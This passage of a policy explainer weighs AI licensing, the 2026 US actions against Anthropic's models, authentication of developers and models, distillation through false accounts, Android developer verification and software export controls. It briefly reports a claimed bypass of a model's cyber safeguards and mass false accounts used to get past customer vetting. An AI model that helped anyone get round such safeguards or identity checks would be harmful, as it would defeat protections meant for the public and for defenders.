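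| Licence | What the authority approves | Similar licence elsewhere | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| To train | A planned training run | Test flights of experimental aircraft | Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet |
| To release | A finished model | Sale of new medicines | The developer may already use the model internally, or thieves may take it |
| To operate | A company | Banking | An approved company can still build a dangerous model |

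In 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress to create an agency to license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities". Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* replied that licensing alone would not be enough, especially if it covered only the most capable models.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) made a fuller case for licensing. It proposed a licence to release a frontier model widely, and possibly another to train one. Its 24 listed authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as Gillian Hadfield and Sara Hooker, though not all of them endorsed every claim.

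Before release, the developer would test the model for dangerous abilities, check how reliably it does what people intend, and let outside experts examine it. The results would determine what happened next:

- **Severe harm is very unlikely:** the developer can release the model without special restrictions.
- **Tests find no severe risk but leave real doubt:** the developer limits who can receive the weights and watches closely for new dangers, perhaps for 12 months.
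- **Some uses are dangerous:** the developer adds safeguards, such as identity checks on users and limits on fine-tuning.
- **The risk is severe and nobody can reliably reduce it:** the developer keeps the model back, protects it from theft and considers deleting it.

A licence to train would depend on the developer's precautions, such as guarding against theft and assessing risks before each training run. Anderljung and colleagues thought that licensing was justified only for AI that might cause large-scale harm, and that it could be excessive for the models of 2023.

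### Acting before anyone is harmed

Their first reason for licensing is that a model's abilities can surprise its developer. Nobody can test a general-purpose model on every possible task, and users keep finding new ways to get more out of it, such as telling it to reason step by step, which helps some models solve harder problems. A rule on how hospitals or power stations use AI would not stop a criminal from using a dangerous ability that the developer had missed.

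Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, reviewed a draft of the paper and turned his criticism into an essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). He argues that a model only turns some numbers into others, so nobody can do harm merely by developing one. He would punish harmful uses and make companies disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. If AI could help someone make a pathogen with a benchtop DNA printer, he would secure the printers, which he considers a much smaller job than controlling the world's computers.

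Anderljung and colleagues also want companies that make DNA to screen their orders, so the disagreement is about whether such defences are enough. Punishment does little to deter someone willing to start a pandemic they don't expect to survive. Howard's claim about development is in tension with his prediction that people will use bribery, blackmail and hacking to steal the best models. If thieves are likely to take a model before its release, a government has good reason to care how the developer guards it during training.

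### Weights that nobody can recall

Nobody can recall published weights, and weights shared with only a limited group may leak. When Meta gave selected researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted them on public websites within a week. Anderljung and colleagues therefore want the safety check to come before release. They compare this to security researchers keeping a software flaw secret until the manufacturer has had time to fix it.

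Howard believes a licence that required developers to guarantee that their models will stay safe would end open frontier models. Anyone can fine-tune downloaded weights for a new purpose, so a developer who releases them can never guarantee this. Only companies that kept their models to themselves could get a licence. He thinks society would be safer if security experts everywhere could study and use the most powerful models, because most people will use them to create and protect things.

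The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan extended the argument about defence in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Their main example is the *fuzzer*, a program that finds flaws in other software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have been far better than people at this for years, and anyone can download one. Defenders had better access to their own systems than attackers did, so free fuzzers made software safer. Kapoor and Narayanan would put public effort into similar defences, including rewards for people who report flaws and better screening of DNA orders.

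This argument is strong where defenders can find a flaw and fix it quickly. It is weaker for the schools, hospitals and power grids that Kapoor and Narayanan describe as poorly defended. A hospital with old software and no security team gains little from a free tool that finds its weaknesses. Kapoor and Narayanan also expect defence to require money and cooperation among many public bodies, and admit that the US government is not very good at this.

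### A small number of developers

Licensing appeals to Anderljung and colleagues on practical grounds because few companies can afford to train a leading model, so a government could supervise those companies instead of millions of users.

Critics doubt that the number of developers able to train dangerous models will stay small. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, point out that training an image-recognition model to a given standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. They estimate that Falcon, one of the best open language models of mid-2023, cost less than $1 million to train on 384 chips over two months. They think licensing could delay the spread of dangerous models by a few years at most, because eventually too many people would be able to afford one for any government to police.

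Howard adds that gamers could pool their graphics cards to train large models. People have since trained models by pooling computers, but still far below frontier scale. For now, this gives little reason to think that licensing frontier models is impossible, though it gives more reason to expect that licensing will not contain any particular ability for long.

The other objection is that licensing would keep the number of developers small. A new company would need permission to compete with established ones, and Howard fears that an unelected licensing board could become the most powerful group in the world. Kapoor and Narayanan worry that if thousands of products depend on the same few models, one security flaw could affect all of them, and a job applicant rejected by one employer's software might be rejected everywhere.

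These two objections partly conflict. If anyone can ignore the licence, it won't protect large companies from competition. But a badly enforced licence could still hold back honest start-ups while missing criminals and foreign governments. Anderljung and colleagues accept that regulation can strengthen established companies, and suggest subsidies to help smaller ones comply.

The effect of licensing also depends on who needs the licence. A large laboratory with its own data centres has too much to lose to ignore a refusal. A firm that rents chips abroad could train there without its home government's permission, but would need a release licence to sell to customers at home. A small group fine-tuning a downloaded model would probably never apply, and officials would be unlikely to notice. Volunteers might have no company to hold a licence.

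Even if developers apply willingly, officials need to know when to refuse a license. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* says it is hard to set a standard for a model that people can use for almost anything. A maker of heart medicine can test it on patients with heart disease, but a general-purpose model has no single use to test. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues found that the field lacked a complete set of tests for dangerous abilities. They also warned that a regulator with too few experts might come to depend on the companies it supervises.

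### China's filings

China's rules describe their procedure as a filing, although it also works partly as approval. A 2024 review by the research group Convergence Analysis traces it to rules from 2021 on algorithms that recommend content, such as those behind TikTok. The duty applies to any algorithm that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The provider has to:

1. assess its own algorithm and write a report on it;
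2. send the government this report, the provider's name and the algorithm's field of use;
3. do so within 10 days of making the service public.

Later rules extended the filing duty to software that generates voice, text, images or video, and then to generative AI services such as chatbots.

China's filing system is registration on paper, because companies can file after launch without asking for permission. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, argues that it has become licensing in practice, since the Chinese government can now veto AI products and decide what they may say. The institute warns that early American checks on models could develop in the same way.

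The Chinese system offers limited evidence on licensing for safety because its main purpose, according to Convergence Analysis, is to keep algorithms in line with the Communist Party's political and social aims. A service's influence on the public triggers the filing duty, regardless of how much compute the developer used or whether the model can write a cyberattack. China's experience does count against the prediction that government approval must cripple an AI industry, since Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models.

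### The American order of June 2026

The United States has no law that requires a licence to train or release a model. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on early government access to new models, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order then asks officials to design a voluntary procedure:

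1. A developer asks the government whether its unfinished model is covered.
2. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can prepare.

An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. Some critics of the draft feared that a voluntary review would turn into licensing. The signed order states that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or advance approval for new models. Just Security, another legal website, argues that Trump couldn't have created such a requirement without an existing law or a new one from Congress.

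The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out weaknesses of a voluntary system. Major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and 30 days might be too short to find a model's risks. The government would also collect sensitive details about the best models in one place, where spies could look for them.

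### Anthropic's 18 days

Ten days after the order, the government used an existing law to get two models withdrawn. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most powerful models. The ban included foreign nationals living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

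The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein found no earlier case of the government enforcing export controls on access to an AI model.

The two sides disagreed sharply about the danger. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could find. Outsiders couldn't easily judge who was right, because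 the letter contained no assessment of the model against any published standard.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that export rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, but a customer who sends Fable a question gets only an answer, not the weights or the code. The government could argue that a foreign company might use enough answers to copy the model through distillation. The essay compares this to ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program does not count as an export under these rules, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

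The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but its ban covered foreigners from every country. At least one lawsuit, filed on 23 June, challenged the government's reading of the law.

The government let Anthropic bring back Mythos 5 for some users a few days before lifting the export controls, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June the Commerce Department wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for Mythos or Fable, and the company began restoring access the next day. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards against hacking and cooperate more with the government.

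### Was it a licensing system?

OpenAI's next release suggested that Anthropic was not a special case. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI gave its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it didn't want this to become normal procedure. On 8 July the press reported that the government had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

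The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that these steps together amount to licensing, even if none does alone. It points out that OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so it could hardly treat the government's request as optional. Critics with other political views agree. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), describes the June order as the start of involuntary approval.

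The administration can point to the order's explicit denial, and nobody has shown that a developer would break the law by refusing the 30-day review. But the letter to Anthropic did impose a licence requirement, backed by penalties under export law. For GPT-5.6 the pressure was informal, though the result for customers was much the same. In both cases the government had the power to hold back a model but no public standard for using that power. Officials reportedly finished the details of the voluntary procedure in early August but declined to publish them.

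This gives some support to Howard's fear of a powerful licensing authority. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who approves the model of a company his family has invested in while holding back a competitor's. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court when the letter arrived, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the decision. The security concern may still have been real, but favouritism is very hard to rule out when the standard is secret.

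Several critics of the June letter still want the government to be able to stop a dangerous release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for this power days before the letter. He wanted decisions to be based on assessments by outside experts, with protection against arbitrary use. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set the standard and the procedure. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, but only with public disclosure, access to the courts and a way for Congress to overturn the decision.

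### What a refusal can achieve

The US government can refuse a licence to Anthropic, but it can't stop Moonshot from publishing a similar model in China. Since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about four to eight months, a refusal delays public access to an ability but can rarely prevent it. Kapoor and Narayanan contrast this with nuclear weapons, where governments can control enriched uranium, which has no known easy substitute.

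A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them. Suppose that in January a company finishes a closed model that is very good at finding software flaws, and an equally good open-weight model appears in July. If officials delay the general release by 30 days but give the model to browser makers and power companies immediately, those defenders have a month to fix flaws before ordinary customers can use it, and six months before attackers can download a similar model and run it unmonitored. Even Kapoor and Narayanan, who oppose licensing, accept that early testing could help defenders in this way.

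The June ban was a poor example of this because it initially cut off all customers, including those who used the models for defence. A longer refusal would also deny ordinary users the benefits of a better model. RANE warns that restrictions on American models could help Chinese companies win foreign customers.

Refusing a licence might also slow foreign competitors, because they can't distil an unreleased model. The delay would be smaller for a company that relied mainly on its own research. No one has measured how much of the progress in open-weight models comes from distillation.

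The lag between closed models and equally capable open ones also limits how long officials can take to review a model. A 30-day review uses up between an eighth and a third of that lag, depending on the estimate. New medicines often spend many months in official review. If an AI regulator took that long, people could often download an equally capable model before the regulator decided.

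## Authentication: proving who is building

Someone has to check that the company named on a licence is the one doing the work. Anthropic had a similar problem in June 2026, when it couldn't reliably tell which of its users were foreign and had to withdraw two models from all users.

Authentication involves three separate questions:

- **Identity:** who is this developer? Passports and company registers help to answer this.
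- **Authorisation:** is the developer allowed to do this? The answer depends on a licence, a contract or a blacklist.
- **Attestation:** is this the software or model that the developer declared? Digital signatures can answer part of this.

A developer that passes one check can still fail another. For example, a laboratory with a genuine name and a valid licence could show officials one model and sell a different one.

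Without authentication, a register only records what developers claim about themselves. Large developers give their names, owners and addresses in New York's disclosure statement, but an official who files it without checking learns only what the developer wrote. Know-your-customer rules for cloud providers have the same weakness. If a customer in Singapore invents a parent company, the provider's records will all agree because the customer supplied them all. To detect the lie, the provider has to check those records against information from another source.

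### Checking companies and their owners

Banks have done this for decades, and a cloud provider or a regulator could copy their procedure:

1. Look up the company in the official register of the country where it was formed.
2. Identify its owners, then the owners of those owners, until the chain ends in people. Shares multiply along the way, so someone who owns 60% of a company that owns 50% of another has an indirect stake of 30% in the second.
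3. Ask the main owners and the person opening the account for government ID, and compare the photograph with a live picture.
4. Check all the names against sanctions lists and trade blacklists, and repeat the check when ownership changes.

The second step is the weakest. Banking rules often cover only people who own 25% or more, so five relatives with 20% each would not be identified. New York's 5% threshold for privately held AI developers is much stricter. Official records may also be incomplete. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from a new duty to report their real owners to the federal government.

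A shell company, which has no real business of its own, can pass all four steps. Its registration and its director's passport are genuine, but the director may take instructions from someone whose name appears nowhere. Prosecutors in the Megaspeed case allege that a defendant used front companies in this way.

The checks still make deception harder. If a two-month-old company with no staff wants to rent 700 H100s, the provider should ask about things a passport doesn't show, such as where the company gets $7 million a year. If the provider keeps copies of the documents, investigators also have a real director to question later.

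### Keys, signatures and certificates

A computer can recognise a developer faster by using a pair of linked numbers, called *keys*, than by checking a passport. The developer keeps the *private key* secret and publishes the *public key*. Only the holder of the private key can make the developer's digital signature, which anyone can check with the public key.

To sign a model file, the publisher runs it through a *hash function*, which turns a file of any size into a short number called a *hash*. With the common standard SHA-256, the hash is 256 bits long, and changing a single weight produces a completely different one. The publisher combines the hash with the private key to make a signature and posts the signature beside the model. A user who downloads the model calculates the hash again, then uses the public key to recover the signed hash from the signature. If the two hashes match, the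 file is the one that the holder of the private key signed.

Suppose a developer signs a file with RSA, one of several signature methods. The public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the file's hash is 4.

- The publisher raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384. Dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 16, which is the signature.
- The user raises 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096. Dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original hash.

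If somebody had altered the file so that its hash was 5, the numbers would not match. Anyone could break this toy version by factoring 33 into 3 × 11 and using those factors to calculate the private key. Real RSA keys typically use numbers of more than 600 digits, which no publicly known method can factor in a useful time.

The signature proves that somebody held a particular key, but not who that was. A *digital certificate* identifies the key's owner. A certificate authority checks the applicant's identity once, then signs a statement that a public key belongs to that person or company until a set date. If someone steals the private key, the authority can revoke the certificate. Web browsers already use this system to recognise websites. A government could issue similar certificates to registered AI developers, and cloud providers could ask for one before starting a very large job.

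Signing a model is cheap. The Open Source Security Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, has published a free tool for it, and Nvidia signs the models in its catalogue. The benefit is narrow. A hospital, for example, can check that a model it downloaded came from Meta and that nobody tampered with it on the way.

The signature doesn't show whether the model is safe, since a developer can sign a dangerous model too. It also doesn't stop people from running unsigned copies, because someone who passes on the weights can leave out the signature and PyTorch will still run the model.

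Suppose a small group downloads a signed model, removes its safety training and posts the result. The signature no longer matches, so a user who checks it can see that this isn't the original. But the mismatch doesn't show what changed. Compressing a model to fit on a home computer also alters nearly every weight and breaks the signature, though the model behaves almost as before. The group could sign its version with its own key, but that would identify the group only if someone had linked the key to a name.

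Regulators would like proof of much more than an unaltered file. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) uses "verification" to mean checking claims about how developers built an AI system and how it behaves. Its list of unsolved problems includes verifying a model's training data, its properties and the computing work behind it. A simpler check is feasible. A developer could give officials the hash of the model they tested, and hardware that reports which program it is running could confirm that customers get the same model. But every update would change the hash, so the developer would have to file a new one each time.

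### How AI companies vet their customers

AI companies already do some of this checking themselves. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) was an early description of the approach, in which a developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets people use it under set conditions. OpenAI did this with GPT-3, which was at first available only to approved users.

Vetting works poorly once a developer shares the model itself, and Shevlane explains that holding back one piece doesn't help much. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published it without the last bit of code needed to generate text. But users could find substitutes online.

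Identity checks have since become stricter for some models. In 2025 OpenAI introduced a "verified organization" status for customers who want to use certain advanced models through its programming interface. Someone at the organisation has to show a government ID, and one ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days.

AI companies have the best reason to ask who a customer is when the work involves hacking, because attackers and defenders ask for the same things. A request to find flaws in a web browser looks the same whether it comes from the browser's maker or a criminal. In February 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives people who verify their identity more freedom to use its models for security work. In April Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations, including companies that maintain widely used software.

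These programmes check authorisation as well as identity, since the company must also decide whether the applicant has a good reason to use the model. That favours well-known applicants. A large bank can easily show that it employs a security team, but an independent researcher has less evidence to offer, even if they are better at finding flaws.

### False accounts at Anthropic

The best public evidence on how often these checks fail comes from Anthropic, which doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. In 2026 it accused several Chinese developers of using false accounts to distil Claude.

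| Disclosed | Accused | Accounts | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | About 24,000 | Over 16 million |
| June | Alibaba, for April to June | 25,000 | Nearly 29 million |
| September | Alibaba, for May to July | Over 3,500 at the peak | Over 151 million |

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million of the February exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The June figures come from a letter to US senators, reported in Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). The last row comes from The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The two Alibaba periods overlap, so adding their figures would count some exchanges twice.

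These numbers are very large for distillation. Stanford trained Alpaca on only 52,000 examples, and the September total is about 2,900 times that. However, nobody outside these companies knows how many of the exchanges were used to train a model.

The accused companies have an interest in denying this, and Anthropic has an interest in alleging it, because it competes with them and campaigns for export controls. Anthropic said it had high confidence in its February attributions, partly because other companies had seen the same activity. According to TechInformed, none of the three laboratories had responded publicly when its article appeared. On 8 September, US agencies made a similar accusation against six Chinese companies. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that none of these figures measures how much distillation has contributed to China's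 AI industry.

People also disagree about what counts as misconduct. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins, and Anthropic itself calls distillation a legitimate method that leading laboratories use on their own models. Anthropic objects to lying to get access and breaking the terms of service, so the dispute is as much about authentication as about copying.

After the February cases, Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups. Judging by its later figures, such checks have limits. At the peak of Alibaba's alleged campaign, between May and July, the accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or up to about 860 each, which is more than the average account in the February cases sent in total. An identity check makes each account more expensive, but a company that gets more out of each account needs fewer of them. If a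 false identity cost $100, 3,500 of them would cost $350,000, which is not much for a company that spends millions on a single training run.

Anthropic's stronger models seem to have been misused less. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and only one, a distillation case, involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. This is weak evidence for vetting, though, because those models were available for only part of the period and the report covers selected cases.

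### Google's rule for Android apps

No country makes everyone who writes AI software prove their identity. Google has started to impose a similar requirement on developers for Android, the operating system on most of the world's smartphones, and this is the closest thing to a test of such a rule.

Android developers already sign their apps, and a phone rejects an update signed with the wrong key. A rule Google announced in August 2025 ties that key to a legal identity, which wasn't required before. According to the campaign group Keep Android Open, a developer must pay a fee, accept Google's terms, show government ID, prove possession of the app's private signing key, and list the identifiers of all its apps. The rule also applies to developers who never use Google's store.

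Google opened registration to all developers in March 2026. In June it began installing a program on most Android phones that checks whether an app's developer has registered (Forsythe, 2026, *Android developer verification*). Enforcement started on 30 September in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, for apps from seven stores, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store. Pogorelec (2026), in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*, reports that Google will extend enforcement to every country from January 2027, and to apps from any source over the following months.

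Google's main argument is about malware. Its *Android developer verification* cites an internal analysis that found over 90 times more malware from *sideloaded* sources (apps installed from outside a store) than on Google Play. An anonymous criminal whose app Google blocks can return the next day under another name, but a verified one would need a new identity each time. The malware figure doesn't show how many criminals this would deter. The rule has applied in four countries for little more than two months, which is too short to judge its effect.

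Most developers have registered. Pogorelec reports that registered apps account for over 99% of Android installations worldwide. This figure counts installations rather than apps, so the rest could still include many small apps.

Google has made several concessions:

- **Small accounts.** Students and hobbyists can share apps without paying a fee or showing ID. Google first limited them to 20 devices and later raised the limit to 50.
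- **An "advanced flow" for experienced users.** They can still install unregistered apps after changing a hidden setting, restarting the phone and waiting 24 hours. They can then allow such apps for seven days or indefinitely.
- **Installation from a computer.** Developers can load an unregistered app through Android's debugging tool with no waiting period.

The delay is meant to stop scammers who pressure people into installing an app during a phone call. Keverenge (2026), in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*, mentions a poll in which 82% of respondents called the process overkill or thought it made Android less open. The respondents were readers of a website for Android enthusiasts, so they hardly represent the people scammers target.

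Google did not exempt open-source stores from the rule, but it published a guide to registering their apps. The guide doesn't resolve the objection of F-Droid, the best-known of these stores. heise's *F-Droid* explains that the store cannot claim its contributors' apps as its own or force those contributors to register with Google. F-Droid warned that the rule "will end the F-Droid project" and similar sources of free software in their present form.

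F-Droid generally takes an app's public source code, checks it and builds the installable file itself, so users can know what code they are running without knowing who wrote it. This method suits open software, where anyone can inspect the code, much better than model weights, which nobody can read for hidden behaviour in the same way.

Google can enforce its rule because it controls a checkpoint on certified Android devices, which come with its services. These make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China, according to an F-Droid count cited by The Hacker News (2026). No company has comparable control over the Linux servers that AI developers use, which run whatever their owners install. A government could still require developers to hold a certificate, but a cloud provider or business customer would have to check it because the server wouldn't.

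### Contributors without names

Many people who write open-source software use a nickname and never meet their collaborators, some for good reason. A programmer in a dictatorship who helps people avoid censorship could go to prison if officials found a list of developers' names. Software Freedom Conservancy's *SFC signs open letter to Keep Android Open* (2026) objects that making developers register their legal names invades their privacy and puts them in danger. The Tor Project, which makes software for anonymous browsing, signed the same letter along with more than 40 other organisations, according to TechRadar's *Proton, Tor, AdGuard among 40+ asking Google*.

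Anonymity can also hide an attacker. Someone calling himself Jia Tan spent more than two years making useful contributions to XZ Utils, a free compression program in most Linux systems, until he had the authority to publish new versions. In early 2024 he published one with his own valid signature and hidden code that would have let an outsider take over many of the computers running it. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the code in March because logging in to a machine took half a second longer than usual.

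An identity check might have deterred Jia Tan or given investigators a lead. But many experts suspect a government was behind the attack, and governments can issue real passports in false names. Having a second person review each release would probably have helped more, and would also have caught honest mistakes.

Pooled training runs can follow the same principle. The checking program in the Covenant-72B run protected the model's quality without collecting participants' names, but it would not help a regulator find someone to hold responsible for what the model could do.

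A regulator could partly reconcile these aims by having people's identities checked without giving their names to AI companies. An issuer would look at a passport once and give the holder a digital credential that proves only that a real person has passed the check and holds no second credential. An AI company could then limit each person to one account, and one laboratory would find it much harder to pose as 24,000 customers, though it could still pay people to lend it their credentials. If a court could order the issuer to reveal a name after a serious crime, the issuer would have to keep the list of names that endangered contributors fear.

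### The power of the issuer

Whoever issues credentials can refuse or withdraw them. Keep Android Open says Google has removed lawful apps at the request of authoritarian governments, and warns that Google could change or remove the bypass for experienced users at any time. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, is also concerned about competition, because registration shows Google which apps other companies are developing and how they distribute them, and could help protect its app store's monopoly.

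AI companies that vet their own customers have a similar conflict of interest, since a start-up seeking access to a powerful model may be a future competitor. Shevlane suggests that other organisations could make these decisions or governments could regulate them. A government issuer would remove the commercial conflict, but the dispute over Anthropic's models in June shows why developers might not trust an official with unpublished standards either.

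Having several issuers would reduce each one's power but give attackers more targets. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued themselves certificates for Google's websites and others. Somebody used one to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. Google had never been DigiNotar's customer, but browsers accepted certificates for any website from any recognised authority. When browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, they also disrupted the Dutch government websites that relied on it.

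These risks are easiest to justify for a company that rents thousands of chips or wants a model that can break into computer networks. Few customers do either, they can afford the paperwork, and one using a false identity could do serious harm. If an issuer refuses such a company, the company should be able to find out why and appeal to someone independent. Requiring the same of everyone who contributes code to PyTorch would expose many more people to these risks, and anyone could still run the copies they already have.

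## Restricting software: frameworks, weights and the sites that host them

Every AI developer needs software, so a government could try to restrict the programs themselves instead of checking who uses them. The argument that software is a chokepoint has four steps:

1. Nearly all developers build models with a few frameworks.
2. A few companies and foundations maintain those frameworks.
3. The maintainers could therefore cut developers off.
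4. Without the frameworks, developers couldn't train models.

*Regulating Machine Learning Open-Source Software* (Ostrowski, 2024) reports that most public research code uses open frameworks, and the PyTorch Foundation and Google maintain the two main ones.

The argument fails at the third step. PyTorch's licence lets anyone copy, change and pass on the code, and the program runs without contacting a server for authorisation. Existing copies would therefore keep working even if the foundation closed its website.

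The maintainers do control future official versions. Their control matters more over time, because somebody has to fix flaws and adapt the framework to each new generation of chips. But other people can do that work on a *fork*, an independent continuation of the last free version. The company behind Redis, a popular database, tightened its licence in March 2024. About a week later, the Linux Foundation launched a fork with support from Amazon and Google.

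The fourth step is also weaker than it looks. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published llm.c, which trains the small 2019 model GPT-2 with about a thousand lines of C and no framework. Writing code to spread a training run over thousands of chips takes far more work, but large laboratories employ people who can do it. Students and small groups depend more on ready-made tools, but they already have copies of them.

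A foundation can at least choose its contributors. In October 2024 the Linux project removed about a dozen Russian developers from its list of maintainers because of sanctions. The developers lost their formal role, but anyone in Russia could still download and run Linux.

### Which software is easiest to control

Software is easier to control if its maker keeps the source code secret, customers need regular updates, and nobody else sells a good substitute. PyTorch is a poor target by these tests, and some less familiar programs are much better. The last column of the table is a rough judgement.

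| Layer | Who could refuse | What a refusal would stop | Actual restriction | Ease of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-design programs | Three main companies | Updates, support and new licences | US letters, May to July 2025 | High |
| Unpublished weights | The developer | The first transfer or release | ECCN 4E091, never enforced | High until a leak or release |
| Drivers and compilers | Nvidia and other chip designers | Support for new chips | Licence terms | Medium |
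| Open frameworks | Nobody, for existing copies | Future official versions | US rule on satellite-image tools, 2020 | Low |
| Published weights | Hosting sites | Easy downloads | Removals and country blocks | Low |
| Published research | Nobody | Very little | Court order against a magazine, 1979 | Very low |

Chip designers use *electronic design automation* software to arrange billions of transistors and check that the chip will work. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens together had more than 70% of the Chinese market for this software, according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025).

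In late May 2025 the US Commerce Department sent all three companies "is informed" letters, the same tool it used against Anthropic a year later. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) explains that the companies now needed a licence to supply any customer in China, because officials saw a risk of military use. Earlier such letters had usually named particular customers. Programs already installed in China kept working, but the companies couldn't provide updates, patches or other services.

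The ban lasted about six weeks, too short to show how long Chinese designers could manage with old versions of the software. Synopsys received its letter on 29 May and another lifting the restrictions on 2 July, according to a company statement (Synopsys, 2025). Cadence, whose letter came on 23 May, also began restoring its customers' access, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025).

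The ban had little to do with safety. Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025) describes it as a response to China's delays in approving rare earth exports. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Design Software Makers Win US Reprieve in China Trade Deal* (2025) reports that the United States lifted it as the two countries carried out a trade deal. The episode shows that a government can cut off this software within days, but also that such a control can easily become leverage in trade talks, which makes it less dependable as a safety measure. A ban would also affect AI slowly, since a company that can't design a new chip can still train models on the chips it has.

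Drivers and compilers are closer to the training. Nvidia's CUDA software turns a program's calculations into instructions for Nvidia's chips. Much of its code is secret, and only Nvidia can fully support a new chip on the day it goes on sale. But CUDA is free to download and works offline, and Nvidia limits its use mainly through contracts. Since 2017 the licence for its gaming-card drivers has forbidden most use in data centres, and CUDA's licence restricts attempts to translate its output for competitors' chips. Nvidia can enforce these terms against companies it can sue, but they won't stop smugglers.

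A government could order Nvidia to withhold new versions of CUDA from a country. This would mainly hurt buyers of new chips, and the government could stop them more directly by blocking chip sales. AMD, Google and Huawei make their own equivalents of CUDA, and PyTorch can run on all of them.

In January 2020 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export certain programs that train neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images. The rule did not affect general frameworks.

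Published research is the hardest to control, because a good engineer can rewrite a program from a clear description of its method. In 1979 the US government persuaded a court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material (Mark and Scher, *Governing AI R&D*, 2025).

### The control on closed weights

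Weights are easiest to control before the developer publishes them, when one company holds a few copies on guarded machines.

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to control them at this stage. As part of its AI Diffusion Rule it created export category ECCN 4E091, which covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), had several parts:

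- A developer needed a licence to send such weights abroad. There was an exception for companies from the United States and certain allied countries, if they stored the weights securely.
- The control also applied to weights that a developer trained in a foreign data centre with restricted American chips, and to fine-tuned or compressed versions of them.
- A cloud company that helped a customer from most other countries train such a model was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export it.
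- A data centre storing the weights had to limit how fast any connection could send data out. If the whole model could leave within six months at that speed, users could reach it only through a narrow, well-defined interface.

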